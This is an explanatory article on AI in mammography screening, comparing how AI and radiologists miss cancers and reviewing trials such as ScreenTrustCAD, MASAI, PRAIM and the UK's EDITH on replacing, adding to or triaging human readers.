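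Radiologists can usually compare a mammogram with earlier ones and notice that a faint patch has grown. The systems that Kühl, Waugh, Kelly and their colleagues tested used only the current images. If this puts an AI at a disadvantage, it should do relatively better at a woman's first screen, when nobody has earlier images. Kelly and colleagues found that it did. At first screens, the AI flagged 7.1% of women, while the first reader flagged 11.8%. The AI also found slightly more cancers, 10.0 per 1,000 against 9.19, although that difference could be chance. At later screens, it found more cancers than the human readers but also flagged more women.

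An AI can also miss a cancer when it doesn't consider two signs together. Waugh and colleagues describe a woman who had clearly swollen lymph nodes in her armpit and a 29 mm cancer hidden in dense breast tissue. Both radiologists recalled her, but the AI scored her 7 out of 10, too low to flag her. The researchers attribute the low score to the AI not taking the lymph nodes into account.

Dense tissue is a problem for both radiologists and AI because it appears white on a mammogram, as tumours do. Studies disagree on which it hampers more, and the numbers of missed cancers they compare are very small. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, none of the AI's eight misses were in the two densest categories of breast. But Zeng, Houssami and colleagues' 2024 review of seven earlier studies, *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, includes one in which six of an older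 AI's seven misses were in dense breasts.

There is better evidence that cancers that are hard for people to find are also hard for AI. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) studied 729 Australian cancers. Every woman had an earlier mammogram that two radiologists had independently called normal. Specialists re-examined those mammograms and judged that the original readers had missed a visible cancer in about a quarter of cases. One AI model found 83.0% of these missed cancers and 89.5% of the others. A second model found 79.8% and 87.3%.

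Jiang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that adding an AI to two radiologists might identify more than 82% of the cancers that double reading overlooks. The better model also found about 89% of the cancers that specialists could not see on the earlier images even in hindsight. An AI could hardly do that from those images, so it was almost certainly reading the later ones, on which radiologists had already found the cancer. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the overlooked cancers the AI would have caught at the time.

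It does show that cancers that two people had missed were harder than average for an AI to detect at a later screen. The models also did worse when two radiologists, both told that a cancer was present, drew boxes around it in different places. The better model's sensitivity was 95.5% where the boxes matched almost perfectly and 90.8% where they matched poorly.

### Whether different errors make the pair safer

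An AI flag helps a woman only if it leads someone to her tumour. Most studies count the AI as correct if it flags a woman who has cancer, even if it marks a harmless spot. Only one of the seven studies in Zeng and colleagues' review reported how often an AI marked the wrong place.

Kelly and colleagues checked whether Google's system had marked the right place. When it flagged an interval cancer, it marked the correct breast 88.0% of the time and the tumour itself 58.1% of the time. For cancers found at the next screen, the figures were 85.7% and 53.1%. The exact locations come from only two of the five services, but if those are typical, the AI marked the actual tumour in about 15% of interval cancers (0.250 × 0.581) and 13% of next-screen cancers. Counting only those, the AI caught about 154 of the 1,125 cancers that the services had missed, or 14%, compared with 25% when location is ignored.

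Some of the looser matches were probably due to chance. The AI flagged 5.7% of women without cancer, so it would have flagged a similar share of women whose tumours were still invisible. The wrong-breast errors also suggest chance matches. If 12% of the flags on interval cancers were in the wrong breast, roughly another 12% were probably in the right one by accident. Together, these two groups make up about 6% of all interval cancers.

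The stricter count may be too harsh, since a flag in the wrong place can still make somebody look again and notice the real tumour. Researchers also cannot apply it to the human readers, who did not mark locations digitally. Some of the readers' correct recalls may have been lucky too.

People must also act on the flag, and in Sossavi and colleagues' study the second readers dismissed 13 correct marks from the AI. Readers are more likely to dismiss correct marks if most of the AI's flags are false alarms, and the AI and radiologists overlap less in their false alarms than in their misses. Among the Australian women who had no cancer diagnosed at the original screen, the radiologists recalled 661 and the AI gave 735 its highest score, but only 202 were in both groups. If the errors were independent, about 65 would have been in both, so phi is 0.22, about half the figure for missed cancers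 in the same study. For false alarms by two blinded English radiologists, the counts from Quinn and colleagues imply a phi of nearly 0.6, though those women were not all at their first screen.

In a service with arbitration, these extra disagreements mean more work for the arbitrators. Kelly and colleagues estimated that using the AI as second reader would raise arbitration reads from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time would still fall by 32%, even if each arbitration read took as long as five ordinary ones. The arbitrators would have to find the 231 extra cancers among many more disputed cases, most of them in healthy women.

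## AI as a separate reader that replaces one radiologist or joins both

The comparisons described so far mostly ran an AI on old mammograms, and no doctor acted on its flags. Hospitals in Sweden, Germany and Hungary have let an AI's flags affect which women came back for tests. In November 2026 the UK began inviting women to a randomised trial.

The basic procedure is the same whether the AI replaces one radiologist or joins two. The AI analyses the images without using the readers' opinions, and the readers record their opinions without seeing its result. If the AI's score reaches the threshold, the case goes to arbitration.

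AI products turn scores into flags in different ways. The German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), used Transpara, which scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and the whole examination from 1 to 10. An examination gets a 10 if any region scores 60 or more, and the study counted only those examinations as flagged. The Hungarian service described in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) used Mia, which combines the outputs of several neural networks. Mia reports only "recall" or "no recall", but it has six preset thresholds.

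If the AI replaces one radiologist, a woman cleared by both the AI and the remaining radiologist returns to routine screening after only one person has looked at her images. If the AI joins both radiologists, it can only add cases for arbitration, so the service finds more cancers while two people still read every woman's images.

Ng and colleagues also mention a compromise in which the AI counts as the second reader only when it agrees with the first. Otherwise a second person reads the mammogram. In tests on old mammograms, this cut second human reads by up to 87% and arbitrations from 3.4% of cases to 1.8%. But a cancer that the AI flags and the first reader misses goes to arbitration only if the second person flags it too, so the service loses some of the benefit of a reader that makes different errors.

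### Choosing the threshold

A service can set the threshold so that the AI finds the same share of cancers as a human reader, as Kühl and colleagues did in Denmark. It can also set the threshold to match a human reader's specificity, so that the AI raises no more false alarms than a person would, or base it on how many extra cases the arbitrators have time to review.

The German counts show how the first two choices could make the AI miss more cancers. At the threshold in use, the AI flagged 102 of the 115 known cancers and 1,121 women without cancer. The average radiologist flagged 88 cancers and 799 women without cancer. Raising the threshold until the AI also found only 88 cancers would have removed many false alarms. But the 14 cancers it no longer flagged might have included some of the ten that neither radiologist had flagged, and those ten were the main reason for using the AI. Raising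 the threshold until the AI flagged only 799 women without cancer would have saved the arbitrators time, but the AI would again have missed some cancers it had previously flagged.

Neither rule measures what the AI adds to the remaining reader, so a more useful measure is the number of extra reviews and recalls per additional cancer detected.

In the Hungarian service's pilot, the AI flagged some women whom two radiologists had decided not to recall. These women made up 11.2% of everyone screened. The service couldn't review that many in daily use, so it switched to a stricter preset threshold, and the share fell to 7.4%. Ng and colleagues then calculated what would have happened at an even stricter threshold. The table combines the extended pilot and the first seven months of daily use.

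| | Thresholds in use | Stricter threshold, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cases for review | 2,210 | 731 |
| Extra women recalled | 70 | 38 |
| Extra cancers found | 24 | 21 |

At the stricter threshold, the service would have reviewed about 35 cases for each extra cancer. Finding the remaining three cancers would have taken another 1,479 reviews, or about 490 each, and 32 more recalls. A service short of radiologists might reasonably accept missing those three cancers, while one with spare time might not. The simulation assumes that arbitrators would have made the same decisions when reviewing a much shorter list.

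An AI that replaces a radiologist may need a different threshold from one that joins two radiologists. When two radiologists still read every mammogram, a strict threshold can be enough, because the AI only has to find the clearest of the cancers they missed. An AI that replaces one of them also has to catch cancers that radiologist would have caught.

Lehnen and colleagues found that none of the examinations that scored 10 solely because of calcium deposits with region scores below 75 turned out to be cancer, while several cancers that appeared as masses scored 9 and so went unflagged. If the AI had ignored the first group and flagged masses that scored 9, it would have found 107 cancers instead of 102, but flagged 1,759 women instead of 1,223. The radiologists had already found every cancer that the AI missed, so a team of two radiologists and an AI would have found no more of the known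 cancers with this change. It might have helped if the AI had replaced one of the radiologists. The researchers devised the rule after seeing these women's results, so it needs testing on other women.

### Reads and arbitrations for 10,000 women

The German figures are detailed enough to trace what happens to 10,000 women under each arrangement. In that programme, any flag sends a case to a consensus meeting of the two readers and a programme director.

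Suppose two radiologists read all 10,000 mammograms. Each flags about 578 women, including 242 whom both flag, so 578 + 578 − 242 = 914 cases go to the meeting. If the AI replaces one radiologist, it flags 796 women, 171 of whom the remaining radiologist also flags, so 578 + 796 − 171 = 1,203 cases go to the meeting. The number rises partly because the AI flags more women and partly because its flags overlap less with the radiologist's.

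| Arrangement | Ordinary human reads | Cases at arbitration | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 20,000 | 914 | 449 | 68 |
| One radiologist and AI | 10,000 | 1,203 | 458 | 72 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 20,000 | 1,474 | 546 | 75 |

The middle row comes from a simulation, for which Lehnen and colleagues averaged the results of their ten radiologists. Replacing one radiologist with the AI saves 10,000 ordinary reads and adds 289 arbitrations. The saving would disappear only if each extra arbitration took as long as about 35 ordinary reads. If each arbitration takes as long as three reads, one for each person at the meeting, total human reading falls by 40%. Adding the AI to two radiologists raises it by about 7%.

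A service that arbitrates only disagreements would see a steeper rise in arbitration, from 672 cases to 1,032.

In simulations by Ng and colleagues, using the Hungarian product as an independent second reader gave a similar saving, reducing human workload by 30.0% to 44.8%. The saving cannot reach half because people must still arbitrate disagreements and read any mammogram the software cannot process. In daily use in Hungary, the software failed to process 1.9% of mammograms.

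### The ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm

The best-known test of replacing one radiologist with AI in a working clinic is ScreenTrustCAD, which Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. It ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in 2021 and 2022 and included 55,581 women aged 40 to 74. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the AI was version 1.1.6 of Lunit's Insight.

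Two radiologists and the AI judged each mammogram, and the radiologists did not see the AI's result. A high AI score could send a case to the consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could therefore work out which cancers each combination of readers would have brought to the discussion. HealthDay (2023) reports that their main measure was cancer found within three months of the mammogram.

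Altobelli, Angeletti and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, give the results as ratios to the 250 cancers the two radiologists found.

| Readers | Cancers found | Ratio to two radiologists | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1.04 | 1.00–1.09 |
| AI alone | 246 | 0.98 | 0.93–1.04 |
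| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1.08 | 1.04–1.11 |

Dembrower and colleagues concluded that all three arrangements were non-inferior to two radiologists, meaning that any shortfall in cancers found was smaller than a limit set for the study.

The totals also show that replacing the second radiologist with AI would have found 19 additional cancers but missed eight that the two radiologists found. All three readers together found 269 cancers and the two radiologists found 250, so only the AI had flagged the other 19. The first radiologist and the AI found 261, so only the second radiologist had flagged the remaining eight. Lehnen and colleagues estimated a similar result in Germany, with ten additional cancers found and four or five missed. Kelly and colleagues' British simulation had a much better ratio of additional to missed cancers, but it also counted cancers that surfaced later and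 that arbitrators might have dismissed.

The AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists and caused fewer false alarms. AuntMinnie reports that false positives fell from 1,382 to 768 per 100,000 women. However, radiologists still decided at the consensus discussion which of the AI's flags deserved a recall, so the figures do not describe a service without radiologists.

### Why a paired study differs from a randomised trial

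ScreenTrustCAD was a paired study, in which all the readers assessed the same women's mammograms. A randomised trial would have assigned some women to two radiologists and others to one radiologist and an AI. One group would probably have included more women with cancer by chance, and the researchers would have had to allow for that difference.

The paired study gave a much more precise estimate than separate groups would have. Both arrangements found 242 of the same cancers, so the comparison depended only on the 27 that one found and the other didn't. This kept the confidence interval narrow, at 1.00 to 1.09. If two separate groups of 55,581 women had produced the same totals of 261 and 250, the interval would have been about 0.88 to 1.24. Such a trial would have needed twice as many women and still couldn't have ruled out that the AI arrangement found a tenth fewer cancers.

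Unlike the studies of old mammograms, this one could also confirm cancers that only the AI had flagged, because radiologists could send those women for tests.

But in a paired study, every woman can benefit from a cancer being flagged by any reader. The eight women whose cancers only the second radiologist had flagged were not left to develop symptoms, so nobody could observe what would have happened to them if AI had replaced that radiologist. The study therefore could not show whether replacing a radiologist leads to more or fewer interval cancers, or how radiologists behave when no colleague will read the same mammogram. They might become more careful or come to rely on the AI. A randomised trial can measure these effects because it puts each arrangement into practice.

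Specialists have drawn different conclusions from the Stockholm study. Fredrik Strand, its senior author, told AuntMinnie that the study and the Swedish triage trial MASAI together made it "safe to say" that AI could assist and replace radiologists' reads. Altobelli and colleagues concluded from the same two studies that AI would not improve on the performance of double reading in Europe, and saw more promise for countries where one person reads each mammogram. Both views fit the results. Finding 11 more cancers among 55,581 women is a small improvement, but a service that could achieve it with half the usual radiologist reads would have good reason to be interested.

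### AI as a third reader

MaMMa Klinika, a screening provider in Hungary, added AI to its normal double reading at four sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third person settled any disagreement. If the result was "no recall" but the AI had flagged the case, an additional arbitrator looked at the images with the AI's markings of suspicious areas. In the extended pilot and the first months of daily use, this extra review found 24 more cancers among 25,065 women, an increase of 7%. The service recorded the type of 18 of these cancers, and 15 of those were invasive. Ng and several of her co-authors worked for Kheiron, which made the AI.

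The extra recalls found cancer less often in daily use than in the extended pilot. The arbitrators recalled 22 women in the pilot, of whom 13 had cancer, and 48 in daily use, of whom 11 had cancer. This happened even though the stricter threshold should have sent them cases that were more suspicious on average. One possible reason is that three arbitrators read each flagged case in the pilot, but only one did in daily use. With so few cancers, chance could also explain much of the change.

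During the pilots, women recalled because of the AI had already received the result of the double reading. In daily use, the service waited for the additional review before sending any result.

The German study put AI in the same role at six sites between August 2023 and February 2024. Among 15,356 women, two radiologists found 105 cancers, and adding the AI raised the total to 115, an increase of 9.5%. The consensus meeting considered 861 more cases and recalled 149 more women.

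Reviewers therefore examined a similar number of cases for each additional cancer, 86 in Germany and 92 in Hungary. But Germany recalled about 15 more women for each additional cancer, while Hungary recalled about three. German meetings recalled 17% of the cases that only the AI had flagged, and Hungarian arbitrators 3%. The Hungarian radiologists had already recalled more than 7% of all women before anyone looked at the AI's flags, compared with 4.5% in Germany, so they may have left fewer borderline cases. The arbitrators' habits may matter too. The comparison suggests that a service can't predict its extra false alarms from the AI's accuracy alone.

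Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI found in Germany were invasive, and all nine belonged to a group that tends to grow slowly. Four were lobular, a type that often spreads through the tissue without forming a clear lump. The AI flagged 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers in the study, while the average radiologist flagged about half. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the slow-growing cancers that only the AI found might never have caused harm.

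The 13 cancers that the AI missed included four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type that lacks the three main targets for drug treatment. One was in a 65-year-old woman whose mammogram the AI scored 2 out of 10. Only one of her two radiologists flagged it, so the screening would have missed her cancer if the AI had replaced that radiologist.

The AI found eight of the twelve triple-negative cancers and the average radiologist found ten, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. Across all the faster-growing types, the AI flagged 35 of 40 cancers and the average radiologist flagged 36. Replacing a radiologist with AI could still mean finding more slow-growing cancers but missing more aggressive ones, which the overall totals would not show. A service considering replacement should therefore examine which cancers it would miss as well as how many it would gain.

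Neither study followed the women for long enough to count interval cancers. The Hungarian follow-up lasted two to nine months, and the German one ended with the tests that followed the screen. So it is unclear how many of the additional cancers would have caused symptoms before the next screen, or whether finding them early saved anyone from harsher treatment. Neither study compared the AI with a third human reader, who would probably have found some additional cancers too. The studies show that a third opinion from an AI is useful, but not that it is better than one from a person. The AI's practical advantage is that it needs human time only for the cases it flags.

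### Earlier machine re-reading

Laboratories tried this arrangement on cervical smears in the 1990s. PAPNET, which US regulators approved in 1995, used a neural network to pick out the most suspicious parts of smears that a person had already judged normal, so that a person could look at those parts again. It helped laboratories find some abnormalities they had missed, but most of the smears were normal, and many laboratories doubted that the gain justified the cost. In 2018 the Israeli health provider Maccabi began running an AI on prostate biopsies that pathologists had already assessed, and it led them to at least one cancer that a pathologist had missed.

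Altobelli and colleagues note that US regulators have approved marking software for mammography since 1998, of the kind that Strigini and colleagues modelled. It had looked useful in experiments, but Ng and colleagues write that its use in ordinary clinics was followed by more recalls, more biopsies and longer reading times, without better cancer detection. Current AI is a different and more promising technology, but this history is a good reason to test a new system in routine screening before adopting it.

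### The EDITH trial in the UK

The UK is now running such a test, called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), which will compare ordinary double reading with two uses of AI. In November 2026, NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced that recruitment had started at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 sites. The NHS expects nearly 700,000 women to take part over three years. Women who don't want an AI to analyse their images can opt out.

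When the UK government announced the trial in February 2025, it said that the technology "enables just one" specialist to do the work safely and efficiently, a claim the trial is meant to test. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported at the time that five AI products would be in use from April, but the trial started later than planned. Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of the trial's two leaders, now says her team has tested four systems for accuracy. NHS England does not name them.

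The full design appears in a public trial register, in ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). The register gives a target of 660,000 women, divided equally among three groups:

- In the control group, two people read each mammogram.
- In the second-reader group, one person reads the mammogram and the AI then checks for cancers that the person might have missed.
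- In the triage group, the AI reads first, and its score determines whether one person or two will read the images with its result available to them.

Disagreements in any group go to human arbitration. In the second-reader group, the AI reads after the human, so its answer cannot influence the human's first judgment.

EDITH randomly assigns whole clinic days to groups, so everyone screened at a centre on the same day is in the same group. Each centre will use all three arrangements, which prevents differences between centres from distorting the comparison. But the same readers may work in all three groups, and if working with the AI changes how they read, some of that change could carry over to control days and make the groups look more alike.

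The register also assigns one AI product to each centre at random. A product could look better simply because its centres have better readers, so the researchers also plan to compare the products on stored mammograms near the end of the trial. If an AI cannot process a woman's images, for example because she has breast implants, two people will read them. Her result will still count towards her assigned group, so the comparison between groups will include cases the AI could not process.

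Each centre will also have a short introductory period. According to the University of Warwick's *Information for the public*, two people may read the mammogram as usual during this period but also consider the AI's result. This lets staff check the system and get used to its output.

The main outcomes are the numbers of cancers found and women recalled. EDITH will test whether each AI arrangement finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading, a target based on the difference seen in MASAI. It will also test whether each arrangement causes no more than two extra recalls per 1,000 women.

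The target of one more cancer per 1,000 women is demanding for an AI that replaces a radiologist. English screening found about 8.6 per 1,000 in Cooper and colleagues' data, so one more would be an increase of about 12%. In Stockholm, AI and one radiologist found only 0.2 more per 1,000 than two radiologists did. Adding AI to two radiologists found 0.3 more in Stockholm, 0.7 in Germany and slightly under one in Hungary. British women wait three years between screens, so there may be more cancers for an AI to find, and the simulation by Kelly and colleagues suggested a larger gain. Even if the second-reader group misses the target, it could find as many cancers as the control group with far fewer human reads, which a health service short of radiologists might consider a success.

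The recall limit looks easier to meet. Replacing one radiologist with the AI added about one recall per 1,000 women in the German simulation, though adding the AI to both radiologists added almost ten.

The trial's secondary outcomes include arbitrations, workload, costs, and the size, type and grade of the cancers found. The researchers will also examine whether readers' performance varies with the AI product, its threshold, the readers' experience and the time they have spent reading. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, welcomed the trial but told LBC (*NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*) that it "won't be a quick fix" for the shortage of radiologists. He said more than a fifth of breast radiologists were due to retire by 2030.

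EDITH has no results yet. The researchers plan their main analysis for the end of the four-year trial, before they can count the interval cancers. They will analyse those cancers after the women have had a second screen or more than three years of follow-up. Enrolment is due to end in November 2028, according to the trial register, so the interval-cancer results are unlikely before the end of 2031.

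## Using AI to decide which mammograms get two human readers

In triage, an AI scores every mammogram before anyone reads it, and the score determines how many radiologists will read it. Nearly all the women screened have no cancer, so a service can give most mammograms to one radiologist and have a second read only the few that the AI rates as suspicious. This saves about as much reading as replacing one radiologist with an AI, but the AI has a different role in the decision.

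The main evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in south-west Sweden. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. The AI, version 1.7.0 of Transpara, gives the mammogram a score from 1 to 10.
2. A mammogram that scores 1 to 9 goes to one radiologist. One that scores 10 goes to two, as does any that the AI cannot process.
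3. The radiologist sees the score and reads the images without any marks from the AI.
4. If the score is 8 or more, the radiologist then looks again with the AI's marks on suspicious areas.
5. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her or refers a difficult case to a consensus meeting. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest scores, the instruction was to recall the woman unless the AI had raised an obvious false alarm.

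When a mammogram has two readers, the second also sees the first one's opinion, which is normal practice in that region.

An AI that acts as a separate reader has something like a vote, because its flag alone can send a case to arbitration. In MASAI, only a radiologist could recall a woman or refer her to a consensus meeting, but the AI's score could influence every radiologist's opinion. Leaving aside consensus meetings, the chance of missing a cancer is:

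P(missed) = P(score 1–9) × P(one reader misses it, having seen the score) + P(score 10) × P(both readers miss it, having seen the score)

Using AI to decide which mammograms get two human readers extends the "sequential" model that Strigini and colleagues applied to older marking software. If the AI wrongly gives a low score to a mammogram that shows cancer, only one person reads it, and that reader expects to find no cancer.

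Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the readers, and designed the procedure "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. Blinded double reading, by contrast, is meant to prevent one reader's judgment from influencing the other's.

### How the scores divided the work

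An interim analysis of about 80,000 women shows where radiologists found the cancers in the AI-supported group.

| AI score | Women | Human readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One, with marks | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two, with marks | 208 | 72.3 |
| No score | 306 | Two, without AI | 0 | 0 |

About 7% of the women had a score of 10, and they had 85% of the 244 cancers that the group's screening found. The 490 women with the very highest scores had 136 of those cancers.

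The AI-supported group needed 46,345 readings, including those at consensus meetings, and the control group needed 83,231, so triage cut readings by 44.3%. Radiologists referred the same share of cases to consensus meetings, although the researchers had worried that those reading alone would refer more. Lång and colleagues didn't measure the time saved, but estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 readings an hour in both groups.

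The interim analysis was a safety check. The researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, against 5.1 in the control group.

### The final MASAI results

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading, and the analysis excluded 19 of them. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises.

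| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Ratio 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | p = 0.88 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with no measurable loss of specificity. The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate. Most women in the AI-supported group had only one human reader. If a second reader would have caught cancers that the first missed, some of those cancers should have appeared later as interval cancers. A paired study such as ScreenTrustCAD could not observe this.

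MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers choose before seeing the results. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference, not just the best estimate, stays within that margin.

MASAI's non-inferiority margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers with AI-supported reading. The control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the margin allowed about 2.11 per 1,000 in the AI-supported group, or about 19 extra cases among its 53,043 women. Lång and colleagues chose the margin by weighing interval cancers against the reading workload. AI-supported reading passed because the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 1.18, below the limit of 1.20. A screening service that would not risk 18% more interval cancers for 44% fewer readings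 cannot rely on this result alone.

### The 12% fall in interval cancers

Lund University's announcement of the results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, reports "12 per cent fewer interval cancers". There were 82 in the AI-supported group and 93 in the control group. This difference is compatible with no effect. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a confidence interval for the difference of about 7 fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women to 3 more.

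A real fall of 12% would still be worth having, but interval cancers are so rare that, by the usual formula, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

The announcement also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes, based on counts of 43 and 59. Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively. The difference is encouraging but could be due to chance.

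The rise in sensitivity has better statistical support but is harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. Yet the AI-supported group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by much more.

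Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed about 420 in the AI-supported group and 355 in the control group. Chance may account for part of the gap. Some women in the control group probably had cancers that would be found only at their next screen or later, and finding such cancers earlier could help patients. Other extra cancers found in the AI-supported group might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

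One team of 16 mostly experienced radiologists read all the mammograms, with one AI product and one type of mammography machine. Swedish women are also screened every 18 months to two years, so the results may not carry over to England, where a missed cancer has three years to grow before the next screen.

### PRAIM and the choice to use AI

The German study PRAIM was much larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use software called Vara MG. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

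The software gives a "normal" tag to mammograms that it rates as clearly unsuspicious, which were 57% of the total. The radiologist sees the tag in the case list before opening the images. The software also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If the radiologist records one of these as normal, an alert shows the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

The alert appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their opinion for 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that the service would otherwise have missed these cancers, but another reader also examined each woman's mammograms and might have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the alerts that radiologists rejected.

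The researchers had planned to compare an AI group, in which at least one radiologist read each woman's mammograms with the AI, with a control group, in which both radiologists read without it. During the study they learned that some radiologists looked at the tags first. These radiologists read the "normal" mammograms in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because this made consensus meetings easier. As a result, 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group had a "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group, and the control group had more women who were likely to have cancer.

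Comparing mammograms with the same tag shows how much this mattered. The rates by tag below come from the study's published counts.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, tagged "normal" | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Cancers found, not tagged "normal" | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
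| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists had read the mammogram. They estimated how likely each mammogram was to be in the AI group, then gave the most weight to those about equally likely to be in either group. After adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

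The recall result depends even more on the adjustment. The AI group had 16% more recalls before adjustment and slightly fewer after, probably because the radiologists who used the AI most also tended to recall more women. Adjusting for that is sensible, but the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on a statistical model rather than the raw counts.

The researchers also tested their method on a comparison where the AI could have had no effect. The estimated difference was 0.8%, close to the true value of zero, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test cannot rule out a remaining bias more than half as large as the reported gain.

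PRAIM is still useful evidence that AI support can work across many clinics, radiologists and types of machine. MASAI is better evidence that AI support leads to more cancers being found, because a computer assigned the women to groups and radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read in each session. Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women in PRAIM, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, so the concern about overdiagnosis applies here too. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

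### Leaving low-risk mammograms to the AI

In the MASAI interim analysis, radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,000 mammograms they read with scores of 1 to 7. A service might reasonably ask whether anyone needs to read these mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal" in PRAIM, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and the AI group would have missed only 20 of the 1,679 cancers it detected.

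*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, using the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Under the AI strategy, a score of 1 to 7 counted as a normal result with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. Every woman also had ordinary double reading without AI, so nobody in the study relied on the AI alone.

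OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the detailed counts.

| | Double reading without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms with no human reading | 0 | 19,917 |
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also led to 14.8% more recalls. The margin for recalls was 5%, so the strategy failed on recalls. It recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers. Arbitration, which Córdoba lacks, might have avoided some of those recalls, but it might also have missed some of the cancers.

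The AI strategy found 54 cancers that ordinary double reading missed and missed 24 that double reading found, for a net gain of 30. Of those 24, 11 had scores of 7 or lower, so under the AI strategy nobody would have read the mammograms. Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Two radiologists using the AI read the mammograms for the other 13 and did not recall the women.

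The 11 unread cancers are the clearest drawback of having no human reader. They were one for every 1,800 unread mammograms, and more than 5% of the cancers that ordinary double reading found. A single human reader would probably have caught some of them, but perhaps not all, because most were subtle. The study was paired, so it could not measure how the AI strategy would affect interval cancers. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the researchers called for more work on the legal and safety questions before services stop reading low-risk mammograms.

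### Good results without independent errors

A pair of readers can perform well even if one of them adds nothing. Suppose an AI finds 80% of cancers and a radiologist recalls exactly the women it flags. The pair's sensitivity is 80%, higher than the 73.8% in the MASAI control group, but the radiologist has caught none of the cancers the AI missed. Phi, the correlation between their errors, is 1.

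The radiologists in MASAI did not behave like that. In the interim analysis, they recalled only 189 of the 490 women with the highest scores, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. So they were checking the mammograms the AI flagged. How well they checked the ones with low scores is less clear. They found six cancers among mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, but that count doesn't show how many they missed.

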